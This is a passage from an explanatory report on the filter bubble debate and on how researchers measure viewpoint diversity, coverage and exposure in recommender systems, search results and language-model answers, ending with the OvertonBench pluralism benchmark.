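The phrase "any dimension" is also a problem because a user whose recommendations cover fewer topics but more political positions would count as being in a filter bubble. If researchers measure enough kinds of diversity, at least one will probably fall by chance, so they need to choose the dimension before they look at the data.

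### Is the concept worth keeping?

Some critics, including Bruns, doubt that the filter bubble deserves so much attention. He in effect calls it a moral panic, a fear far more widespread than the evidence justifies. Pariser offered anecdotes without a clear definition, so each research team had to supply its own. For search, Bruns cites three studies from 2018 that found substantial overlap between different people's results. The idea has nevertheless become a standard explanation for Brexit and Donald Trump's election, and he concludes that it has drawn researchers away from far more important questions.

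Bruns argues that social media users would end up with a really different picture of the world only if they both sought out their own side and avoided everyone else, and he finds little sign that they do. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. An analysis for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before Germany's 2017 election found that followers of the major parties' Facebook pages often met on pages about news, entertainment and sport. The exception was followers of the far-right AfD, who focused mainly on anti-migrant topics.

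Some of this evidence only weakly supports the argument. The Pew figures record what people believe about their contacts' politics, and two people who follow the same football club may never see each other's political views. Bruns also adds to the confusion he criticises. Under his minimal definition, a filter bubble emerges when people choose to communicate mainly with one another and shut out outsiders. That definition requires no algorithm and would exclude a personalised page of search results.

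Of Dahlgren's nine counterarguments, the most useful for measurement separates a technological claim from a societal one. The technological claim, that personalisation gives people different information, is true but fairly trivial. The societal claim is that personalisation cuts people off from challenging information and polarises society. This would matter a great deal but has little support. Dahlgren warns that defenders of the filter bubble idea can make the societal claim, retreat to the technological one when challenged, and return to the societal claim afterwards.

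Several of his other arguments attack the link between the two claims:

- People seek agreement more than they avoid disagreement. In the research Dahlgren reviews, the average preference for supporting over challenging information was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.46 for political information. The evidence that people avoid challenging information is much weaker. One study even found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit *The New York Times*'s site in the same month.
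- A click doesn't reliably reveal a preference. An atheist may visit a religious website to look for counterarguments.
- Collaborative filtering draws on the behaviour of many users, so it does not leave each person alone in a private bubble.
- Polarisation in the United States has increased most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media.

As Dahlgren recognises, the first argument works only while challenging information is still available. If a recommender has already removed it, people can't read it even if they are willing to. The point about collaborative filtering rules out a bubble containing only one person, but thousands of similar users could still get the same narrow recommendations. His review also came out before the experiment on X, which showed that a feed can change what people think, but not that it polarises a society.

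A vague concept can still point to a real harm if researchers break it into parts they can measure. Stray and colleagues take roughly this position. They consider the term too muddled to guide empirical work but keep the underlying concern, which they describe as a feedback loop. What people engage with affects what the system shows them, which affects what they think and, in turn, what they engage with next.

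Their worked example is a video platform that might be pushing people towards violent extremism. Researchers would build a classifier that scores how extreme each video is, and use it to score both the videos the platform recommends and the ones people watch. A survey would measure sympathy for violent radicalisation. Separate experiments with real users would then test each link in the loop. For the first link, researchers could use a browser extension that engages with extreme videos in the background, and see whether the recommendations change.

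Stray and colleagues think all three links probably exist, although the effects may be small and vary with context. Earlier studies measured each link differently, so nobody can yet combine their results into evidence for a complete loop. The critics are right that "filter bubble" is a poor name for a variable. That is a reason to measure the parts properly, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

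### Lessons for measurement

The disagreements suggest six rules for anyone who wants to measure how narrow people's information is:

1. Define the construct first. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (2026) presents an index of filter bubble effects that includes people's awareness of algorithmic curation and how diverse they perceive their sources to be. Someone whose feed leaves out half of a debate may honestly rate its sources as diverse, so this index and a recording of the feed could give opposite results for the same person.
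2. Choose a baseline and justify it. In the 2015 Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues, the cross-cutting share of hard news in people's feeds was barely lower than among the stories their friends had shared, but much lower than it would have been among stories from random users. The first baseline isolates the effect of Facebook's ranking, while the second also includes the effect of people's choice of friends.
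3. Separate exposure from choice. Nguyen and colleagues (2014), whose study is among those that Albert and colleagues coded, measured the diversity of what a recommender offered and of what users consumed. They also compared people who followed the recommendations with people who ignored them. If both groups narrow equally, the recommendations are unlikely to be the main cause.
4. Measure change over time. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues (2022) queried a recommender from 19 locations to find out how the results differed. A single round of queries like this can show that location matters, but not that anyone's results are getting narrower.
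5. Report the tails as well as the mean. Dahlgren cites a German study of 4,000 people with a browser add-on, in which between 1% and 3% of identical political searches on Google led to very different results. An average would have hidden these cases, and it could not have shown whether they were scattered at random or kept happening to the same few people.
6. Do not infer effects from exposure. Eye-tracking research that Dahlgren cites found that people do not always remember what they have just seen on social media. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook by about a third, attitudes did not detectably change. But unchanged opinions don't prove that nothing was lost. If a person never comes across the best argument against her view, surveys before and after will both record the same opinion, and only a comparison with people who did see the argument can show whether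 it would have changed her mind.

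## How do recommender and search researchers measure diversity, coverage and exposure?

If a filter bubble is a fall in the diversity of what a system recommends, researchers need a way to measure diversity. Many measures exist, and a list that looks varied by one can look one-sided by another. Most of the older measures come from work on films, shopping and web search, where variety mainly keeps users from getting bored or covers the different meanings of a vague query.

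To compare the measures, suppose a reader searches for rent control and gets five articles. The top four argue for it (position A) and the last argues against it (position B), so the list is AAAAB. All scores for this list are illustrative.

### Diversity within one list

Intra-list diversity is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list:

$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

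where *n* is the number of items and *d(i,j)* is the distance between items *i* and *j*. If articles with the same position are at distance 0 and articles with different positions are at distance 1, AAAAB scores 0.4, because four of its ten pairs differ.

The result depends heavily on how researchers define distance. They could compare viewpoints or sources, but Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, report that they mostly compare words. Two articles that make the same case in different words then count as diverse. In an extended version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) calculated a word-based score for four neural news recommenders on data from Microsoft News. All four scored between 0.98 and 0.99, so the measure barely distinguished them. A list of the most popular articles scored 0.92, possibly because many were about sport or lifestyle and used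 similar words.

Polarised lists can also score higher on intra-list diversity than lists that cover the full range of views. If a list has one article at each point on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for, the average pair is 2.7 points apart. If four of the seven articles are at one end and three are at the other, the average rises to 3.4, even though the list has no moderate articles.

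Subtopic recall is the share of known subtopics that appear among the top *k* results:

$$\text{S-recall@}k = \frac{\text{subtopics in the top } k \text{ results}}{\text{subtopics in total}}$$

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search for "orange", which could mean the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family or a river in Namibia. A page with results on three of these five meanings has a subtopic recall of 0.6. The same formula works for positions on a disputed question. If each letter is the position one result takes, AAAAB scores 1.0 when A and B are the only positions, but 0.67 when there is a third. The score therefore depends on who drew up the list of positions. It also does not measure balance, since AAAAB scores the same as ABABA.

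Alpha-nDCG, which Charles Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2008, takes account of both repetition and order. Each result earns credit for every subtopic it covers, but the credit shrinks if higher results have already covered that subtopic:

$$\alpha\text{-DCG@}k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \sum_{s} J(r,s)\,(1-\alpha)^{c(r,s)}$$

*J(r,s)* is 1 if the result at rank *r* covers subtopic *s* and 0 otherwise, and *c(r,s)* is the number of results ranked above *r* that cover *s*. The logarithm reduces the credit for results further down the page. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible list gives a score between 0 and 1.

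With α set to 0.5, the four A articles score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 before the discount for rank, and the B article scores 1. If the search engine had plenty of articles on both sides, the best possible list would be ABABA, and relative to that list AAAAB scores 0.86. Moving B up to second place raises the score to 0.93. But a completely one-sided list, AAAAA, still gets a fairly high score of 0.69, because each additional A article adds to the total. A lower α makes this problem worse, and at α = 0 repetition isn't penalized at all.

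Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list divides among categories, and its exponential gives the effective number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad D = e^{H}$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of items in category *i*. Ecologists use the effective number to measure the diversity of species. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, use it to count how many distinct, equally common language models there are in a group. If every category has the same share, the effective number is simply the number of categories.

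For AAAAB, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 and the effective number is 1.65. A list with a single position would have an effective number of 1, and an even split between two positions would have 2. The effective number is easier to interpret than the entropy because going from two equally common positions to four raises it from 2 to 4, whereas the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

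Rare positions add little to the effective number. If 96 of 100 articles take one position and the other four take one position each, there are five positions but the effective number is only 1.25. A list that splits evenly between two of the five positions scores 2.0, although it omits the other three. Researchers who care about omissions should therefore report subtopic recall as well. The effective number also treats all categories as equally different, so splitting one argument into two near-identical versions raises the number.

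### Viewpoints in ranked search results

People pay most attention to the top of a results page, and experiments have shown that reordering results to favour one side can change opinions. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, measured viewpoint bias with tools from research on fairness. A fairness test might check whether gender affects how high a job site ranks candidates. Draws and colleagues instead check whether the viewpoint of a document affects its rank. Their measures all have the same form:

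$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F(i)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

*F(i)* compares the mix of viewpoints among the top *i* results with the mix in the whole list of *N*. The logarithm gives the top ranks more weight, and *Z* rescales the total so that the most biased order should score 1. A score near 0 means viewpoint has little to do with rank.

The measures differ only in how *F* makes the comparison:

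- Normalised discounted difference (nDD) takes the share of documents with a chosen "protected" viewpoint, such as a minority view, and subtracts its share in the whole list, ignoring the sign.
- Normalised discounted ratio (nDR) does the same with the ratio of protected to other documents.
- Normalised discounted Kullback-Leibler divergence (nDKL) uses a standard measure of how far one distribution *P* is from another distribution *Q*, $\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$.
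- Normalised discounted Jensen-Shannon divergence (nDJS) averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of *P* and *Q* from their midpoint. This divergence can't exceed 1 with base-2 logarithms, which makes it practical for comparing many viewpoints at once.

To test how the measures behave, Draws and colleagues simulated lists of 700 documents with seven viewpoints, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting zoos. They set ranking bias, or how strongly viewpoint affected rank, at 21 levels and generated 1,000 lists for each. All four measures were lowest with no ranking bias and rose as it grew. nDD was best at distinguishing mild levels of bias, and nDKL at distinguishing severe ones. The researchers advise against nDR because their rescaling did not work properly for it and some averages exceeded 1. nDJS stayed at about 0.21 or below even in the most biased lists, so a score of 0.2 indicates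 a very different level of bias on nDJS than on nDD.

All three measures for a protected viewpoint were less sensitive when that viewpoint was at the bottom of the list than when it was at the top. In the rent control example, with B as the protected viewpoint, AAAAB has an nDD of 0.48, while BAAAA has the maximum of 1. BAAAA scores higher because its first result is 100% B in a list that is only 20% B, which is a bigger gap than having no B in the first four results. By this measure, putting the minority view last is less biased than putting it first. No order of these five articles scores below 0.38, so short lists look biased however the search engine orders them.

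A more serious drawback is that the measures compare the top of a list with the whole list. Suppose a search returns 45 articles in favour of zoos and five against, with the five spread evenly through the ranks. The score is close to 0, although the results are heavily one-sided. To detect this, researchers need to compare the list with a target from outside it.

Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, set such a target, and also took account of the reasons behind each position. Their measure, normalised discounted viewpoint bias, is a weighted average of three kinds of bias:

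$$\text{nDVB} = \pm\,\frac{a\,\lvert \text{polarity bias}\rvert + b\,\text{stance bias} + c\,\text{logic bias}}{a+b+c}$$

Polarity bias is how far the average stance is from neutral. Stance bias is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the results and an even spread over seven stances, from strongly against to strongly for. Logic bias is the same measure applied, within each stance, to seven kinds of reason, such as moral, economic or ecological. The researchers calculate each bias for the top result, the top two, and so on, then combine these scores, giving less weight to those that cover more results. The sign of the final score shows which side the list favours.

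They applied the measure to 30 lists of up to 50 results from two search engines, on atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms. Absolute bias ranged from 0.20 to 0.53, and most lists leaned towards the supporting side. Neutral queries often returned results as biased as those from queries that asked for one side. Reordering the results with a diversification algorithm lowered average bias in the top ten from 0.47 to 0.35. Letting the algorithm choose from all the results for a topic, across queries and search engines, lowered it to 0.29, which suggests that some of the bias came from the set of documents each search retrieved.

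Aiming for an even spread of viewpoints is a value judgement. Draws and colleagues chose topics without a scientific answer, and they warn that giving all viewpoints equal space on a medical question could harm users. Reasons are also harder to label than stances. Six experts agreed closely on stance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on the seven kinds of reason ranged from 0.36 to 0.86.

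### Coverage and exposure across a whole system

A service can give every user a varied list and still ignore most of what it has to offer. Catalogue coverage is the share of all available items that it recommends to at least one user:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lvert \bigcup_u L_u \rvert}{\lvert I \rvert}$$

*L*ᵤ is the list for user *u*, and *I* is the catalogue. Coverage rises when a service recommends obscure items, but an item counts the same whether it appears once or a million times. A news app could reach 100% coverage by showing each neglected article to one person. Some researchers therefore count an item only if it reaches a minimum number of users.

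The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequally the appearances are distributed:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j-n-1)\,x_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}$$

*xⱼ* is the number of times item *j* appears, with items sorted from least to most frequent. The index is 0 if all items appear equally often and approaches 1 if a single item in a large catalogue gets all the appearances. Some studies report an inverse Gini index, where higher values mean more equality, as *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) notes.

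The Gini index can change a lot depending on whether it includes items that never appear. If an app shows 50 of its 100 articles equally often and never shows the other 50, the index is 0.5. Leaving out the unseen articles lowers it to 0, which means perfect equality. Equal exposure for articles also doesn't mean equal exposure for viewpoints. If 90 of the 100 articles favour rent control, 10 oppose it and all appear equally often, the index is 0 but readers see nine articles in favour for every one against.

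To measure viewpoints directly, researchers can add up the attention that each group of items is likely to get at its position in the list. The exposure of group *g* is

$$E(g) = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of the position of item *i*. Two common weights are 1/rank and the gentler 1/log₂(rank + 1). The table shows how they affect B's share of exposure.

| List | No discount | 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 1/rank |
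|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAB | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| BAAAA | 20% | 34% | 44% |

B's share in the same list can therefore be 9%, 13% or 20%, depending on what the researcher assumes about attention. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose 1/rank because readers of a news site see only a small part of a long page. They note that the gentler discount may suit search better, because people looking for something specific are more willing to scroll. Adding up exposure over all users gives each viewpoint's share for the whole service.

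Calibration compares a list with what the user liked before. Harald Steck, who coined the term "calibrated recommendations" in 2018, used the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Their recommendations should be about 70% romance and 30% action. He measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C(p,q) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}$$

*p(g)* is the share of genre *g* in the user's history, and *q(g)* is its share in the list. The tilde marks a version of *q(g)* with a little of *p(g)* mixed in, which avoids dividing by zero when the list lacks a genre.

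A list with seven romance films and three action films scores 0, the best possible. With a mixture of 1%, a list with nine romance films and one action film scores 0.22, and one with only romance films scores 1.64. Removing a minor interest entirely therefore worsens the score much more than shrinking it does. *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (2022) describes two alternatives, the Hellinger and chi-square measures. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) gives more weight to items near the top of the list.

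da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on the method. Developers usually let an ordinary recommender pick its best candidates, most often 100, and then choose from these to balance predicted relevance against calibration. This stops a strong interest from crowding out weaker ones. But calibration reproduces a narrow history as faithfully as a broad one. If a reader has only ever opened articles in favour of rent control, a list with nothing else has a perfect score. Calibration can then make recommendations less diverse, and a low score is no evidence that a user is outside a filter bubble.

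### Metrics derived from models of democracy

None of these measures settles how much diversity a news service should aim for, or of what kind. The law scholar Natali Helberger argued that this depends on what one expects of the media in a democracy, and described four models:

- In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need. A recommender should follow their interests, and a diet of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if they chose it freely.
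- In the participatory model, citizens play an active part in society. A recommender should inform everyone about the same important topics, in a style that suits each reader, and reflect how common each viewpoint is.
- In the deliberative model, citizens compare opposing ideas in search of agreement. A recommender should present different viewpoints equally and in a calm tone.
- In the critical model, the media challenge existing power. A recommender should amplify marginalised voices and leave room for emotion and provocation.

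*Recommenders with a mission* turns these models into five metrics. Calibration compares the topics and difficulty of the articles in a recommended list with those in the user's reading history. Fragmentation compares the news stories that different users get. The other three compare the list with all the articles the system could have chosen from. Activation compares the strength of emotion in the articles, representation compares their viewpoints, and alternative voices compares how often people from minority groups appear.

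The original metrics had different scales. Calibration ran from 0 to infinity, for example, and activation from −1 to 1. Most of them also ignored the order of the list. RADio replaced all five formulas with a single one, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}$$

*Q* is the distribution in the recommendations, *P* is the distribution in whatever the metric compares them with, and *M* is the average of the two. Items near the top of the list count more. The score is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap.

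A high score means a large difference, which may be good or bad, as *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) also stresses. The RADio team set out which scores suit each model. A dash means the metric doesn't matter much for that model.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration by difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
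| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Proportional | Equal shares | Reversed |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The models differ most directly on representation. Viewpoints should appear in proportion to their presence in the available articles under the participatory model, in equal shares under the deliberative model, and with the proportions reversed under the critical model. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the available articles on a question take position A, a third take B and a sixth take C. The next table shows how far three six-item lists diverge from each model's target, ignoring order, with lower values being better.

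| List | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 2 B, 1 C | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 2 A, 2 B, 2 C | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 A, 2 B, 3 C | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The first list is perfect by the standards of the participatory model but the worst of the three by those of the critical model. The liberal model has no target for representation, so an editor who follows it would check whether the list suits the reader's interests.

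The target should change for each model. If an editor with critical aims instead measured every list against the available articles and looked for a high score, the third list would score 0.35, but a list with only A articles would score 0.56, even though it excludes the minority views completely. *Recommenders with a mission* avoids this by first reversing the proportions in the target. The extended RADio paper is less careful in one example, where it treats high divergence from the available articles as a sign that a system suits critical aims. A random selection of articles did best on that basis, though the researchers do not treat this result as a recommendation.

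The researchers tested RADio on the Microsoft News data with four neural recommenders, a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The neural recommenders matched readers' past topics best, with divergences of 0.57 to 0.58 against 0.66 for the random selection. Fragmentation was high for every method, at 0.88 to 0.90 for the neural recommenders and 0.89 for the most popular articles. The popularity ranking ignores personal taste but still gave readers very different news, probably because each system could only rank the articles that Microsoft had originally shown to each reader, and these already differed.

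The inputs to some of the metrics are crude. The software measured representation by looking for politicians and parties, which shows who appeared in an article but not what it argued. It measured activation by the strength of positive or negative language, so a furious article and a joyful one could score the same. For alternative voices, it counted a person as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page, a method the researchers call "largely oversimplified". Even with better labels, counting mentions would not show whether an article lets people from minority groups speak or is hostile to them.

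RADio also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one. If the standard is the available articles, a one-sided newsroom can get a perfect score by reproducing its own slant. *D-RDW* (2025) likewise advises checking the dataset's mix before interpreting activation or representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest outside standards, such as competitors' coverage or each party's strength in government.

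Combining two metrics can reveal more than using either alone. *Beyond Digital Echo Chambers* (2023) applied fragmentation and representation to online discussions of immigration and, for comparison, daylight saving time, a less polarised topic. Both scores were lower for immigration. Pro-immigrant views regularly met with opposition, while anti-immigrant views mostly circulated in echo chambers. An average for the whole discussion would have hidden this difference.

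### Two users with five items each

A final invented example shows why researchers need separate measures of individual lists, differences between users and the overall mix. Two users get five articles each, and there are only two positions, A and B.

- In case 1, Ana gets four A articles and one B article, and Ben gets four B articles and one A article.
- In case 2, both get four A articles and one B article.

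| Measure | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity of each list | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subtopic recall of each list | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effective number for each list | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Effective number for both lists together | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Fragmentation (RADio formula, ignoring order) | 0.53 | 0 |

The first three rows don't distinguish the cases, because each user's list is equally lopsided in both. When the lists are combined, the ten articles in case 1 split five to five, so the effective number is 2.0. In case 2 they split eight to two, and the effective number stays at 1.65.

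The last two rows measure the same thing in different ways. In case 1, the combined effective number is 1.21 times the number for each list. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the lists is 0.278 before taking the square root, and 2 to the power of 0.278 is 1.21. When two lists have the same length and the same effective number, the combined effective number is always that number multiplied by a factor that measures how much the lists differ. When the lists are identical, as in case 2, the factor is 1.

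Someone who measured only fragmentation would therefore report a problem only in case 1. Yet case 2 is narrower overall, with B getting only a fifth of the attention. In case 1, Ana and Ben together see as much of B as of A, but this isn't clearly better for them, since each still gets a one-sided list. A deliberative editor would object to case 1 because the two users' lists differ, and to case 2 because the combined coverage is unbalanced.

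Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated shoppers who repeatedly chose from a recommender's suggestions, and the recommender then learned from their choices. The researchers separately measured whether each shopper's suggestions narrowed, whether different shoppers' suggestions became more alike, and whether the system as a whole concentrated on fewer products. Over 15 rounds, recommenders that generate a product's code piece by piece generally kept each shopper's suggestions more varied than conventional recommenders did, and different shoppers' suggestions became alike more slowly. The result is weak evidence about chatbots, because these recommenders still choose from a catalogue while chatbots write their own text. The study also used language models in place of human shoppers.

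### From ranked lists to written answers

Kirsten and colleagues point out that criteria for ranked lists don't directly apply to a generative answer. Several of the formulas still work if researchers apply them to positions within the text instead of items in a list.

For AI answers, subtopic recall becomes viewpoint coverage, the share of a reference set of viewpoints that an answer includes. The effective number can be calculated from each viewpoint's share of the text instead of its share of the articles. If an answer has 200 words on the case for rent control and 50 on the case against, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective number is again 1.65. Fragmentation can be measured between the viewpoints in the answers two people receive, just as it is between those in two lists.

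In an AI-generated answer, a viewpoint's exposure depends on how much text it gets and how early it appears. Readers may stop before the end, so earlier text should probably count for more. But the standard discounts from search describe how attention falls from one link to the next, and it may fall quite differently from one sentence to the next. Until researchers have data on how people read these answers, reporting length and order separately is safer than using a search discount.

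Other parts of the toolkit depend on features that a written answer lacks:

- Ranks: the measures by Draws and colleagues compare the top of a list with the rest of it. An answer has an order but no ranked set of separate documents, and it can combine two viewpoints in one sentence.
- Clicks: calibration needs a record of what the user liked before, and people who read an answer often click on nothing.
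- A fixed catalogue: catalogue coverage and the Gini index need a complete list of items, including those that nobody saw. A language model has no such list, because it can write an almost unlimited number of different answers.

Without a catalogue, measuring representation also requires a new standard of comparison. A standard from outside the system, such as an independent reference set, avoids the problems of using the documents the system retrieved, which outsiders usually can't see in full and which may already be one-sided.

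Labelling also becomes harder. Draws and colleagues gave each document a single stance and acknowledged in their first paper that this oversimplifies a page with several viewpoints, such as a debate forum. A generative answer to a disputed question often contains several viewpoints too, so someone has to divide it into claims and decide which viewpoint each one expresses before applying any of the formulas. Word counts alone can mislead, because 50 words on the case against rent control may explain it or dismiss it.

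## How can the viewpoints in a single answer be counted?

Viewpoint coverage, like subtopic recall, depends on the list that researchers score against. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scored language models' explanations of clinical decisions against a short list of the medical values favouring each of two options, and found average coverage of 0.86. OvertonBench, a benchmark with nearly eight viewpoints per question, found 0.39 with the original version of the same measure. The questions and scoring methods also differed, but the shorter list probably explains much of the gap. A stricter version of the clinical score, which accounted for how much text each side got, was 0.61.

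### Where the list comes from

One source of viewpoints is a survey, in which researchers ask a sample of the population what they think and group the replies. This shows which views people hold and how common each one is. But small samples miss rare views. In a random sample of 60 people, there is a 30% chance that nobody holds a view shared by 2% of the population. A survey also misses arguments that no respondent thinks of on the spot, and it can include views that rest on factual errors.

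Written debates contain more developed arguments. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) compares two sources of them, Kialo and Reddit. Kialo, a debating website, arranges arguments for and against a claim in a clear structure, but its entries are terse and unlike ordinary speech. Reddit, a discussion site, is large and varied but has little structure. Both leave out people who don't argue online, and a list of pros and cons has no obvious place for someone who thinks the question itself is wrong.

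Software can also retrieve documents and extract the positions in them. This is fast and ties each position to a source, but it favours views that institutions publish, and the results depend on which documents the search engine returns. If a view is missing from both the search results and the AI answer being tested, the coverage score won't show the omission.

Experts can add arguments that the public doesn't know and remove claims that the evidence refutes. But they may overlook what people without their training care about. Relying on experts is also hard to scale up, as Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Experts can also disagree about how to classify arguments, as they sometimes did in the 2023 study by Draws and colleagues. Since surveys and experts have different gaps, a survey list with expert additions should miss less than either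 source alone.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Coverage is only one way to judge whether a language model reflects a range of views. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Overton pluralism:** an answer presents all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
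- **Steerable pluralism:** a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model, told to prioritise people with limited mobility, would argue consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents held the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give them in those proportions over many answers.

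Success at one doesn't imply success at another. A model that picks a single position each time can match public opinion perfectly over a thousand answers while every reader sees only one view. A match with the whole population can also hide errors about groups within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50–50 split.

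Coverage in a single answer measures Overton pluralism, which researchers have studied less than the other two types of pluralism. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria, only four addressed it, and all four compared answers with the views of a general population. None tested how well answers cover the range of views within a particular subgroup, such as older people or members of a religious minority.

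### The problem of false balance

Listing every view can mislead readers when the evidence strongly favours one. If an answer gives a refuted medical claim its own paragraph beside the accepted one, the question looks open. This is called false balance, or bothsidesism, and it raises the answer's coverage score whenever the refuted claim is on the list of views being counted.

One reply is to include only reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They also allow further restrictions, for example on safety grounds. A weakness of this definition is that a view can qualify through popularity alone. If a quarter of people believed that a vaccine causes an illness, their belief could count as reasonable even if large studies had found that it doesn't.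 Requiring evidence for every view wouldn't work either, because evidence alone cannot settle whether the death penalty is just.

It seems sensible to apply the evidence test to factual claims and the popularity test to value judgements, but many positions contain both. Someone who opposes rent control may believe it reduces the housing supply, which is a factual claim, and that future tenants matter as much as current ones, which is a value judgement. Whoever compiles the list then has to separate the two.

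Another reply is to keep every view on the list but give some more weight. Weighting by prevalence stops a view held by a few people from counting as much as one held by half the population, but popularity is not evidence, and the false belief about the vaccine would still get a weight of 0.25. Weighting by evidence avoids this problem. Suppose experts give three explanations of a disease weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. An answer that presents only the two weak explanations has an unweighted coverage of 0.67 but a weighted coverage of 0.10. However, someone has to set the weights, and they change only the score, not what readers see. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the answer itself state how much support or certainty each view has, which would help readers too, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

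Researchers can also avoid much of the problem of false balance by choosing questions about values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked people about carbon taxes, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. Some participants still complained of false balance. After reading an answer with one paragraph for school vouchers and one against, a participant wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin". People who are certain of their position may see any opposing argument as false balance, so such complaints are weak evidence that an answer has misrepresented the facts.

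### How OvertonBench works

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, works as follows:

1. The researchers chose 60 questions without a factual answer. Fifteen were about US politics, and 45 were about subjects such as religion, work and family.
2. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions in a few sentences.
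3. For each question, participants read answers from eight language models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
4. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".
5. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
6. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4.

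Coverage for model *M* on question *x* is the share of viewpoints that meet this threshold, and the OvertonScore is the average over all *n* questions:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\} \qquad\qquad \text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Coverage}(M,x_i)$$

*W(x)* is the set of viewpoints on the question, and the term in the sum is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint *y* and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

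Unweighted and weighted coverage can differ widely. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position that supported both regulation and the right to bear arms. An answer that represents only these two has an unweighted coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got exactly these scores. The other seven models scored zero, so none of their answers satisfied even one group.

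Voting has an advantage over grouping similar texts, because participants show which differences matter. Of the statements they voted on, people approved on average of 85% from their own group and 49% from other groups. The groups therefore reflect real differences but overlap a good deal.

### What OvertonBench found

The table gives the main results, after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions where this applies.

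| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
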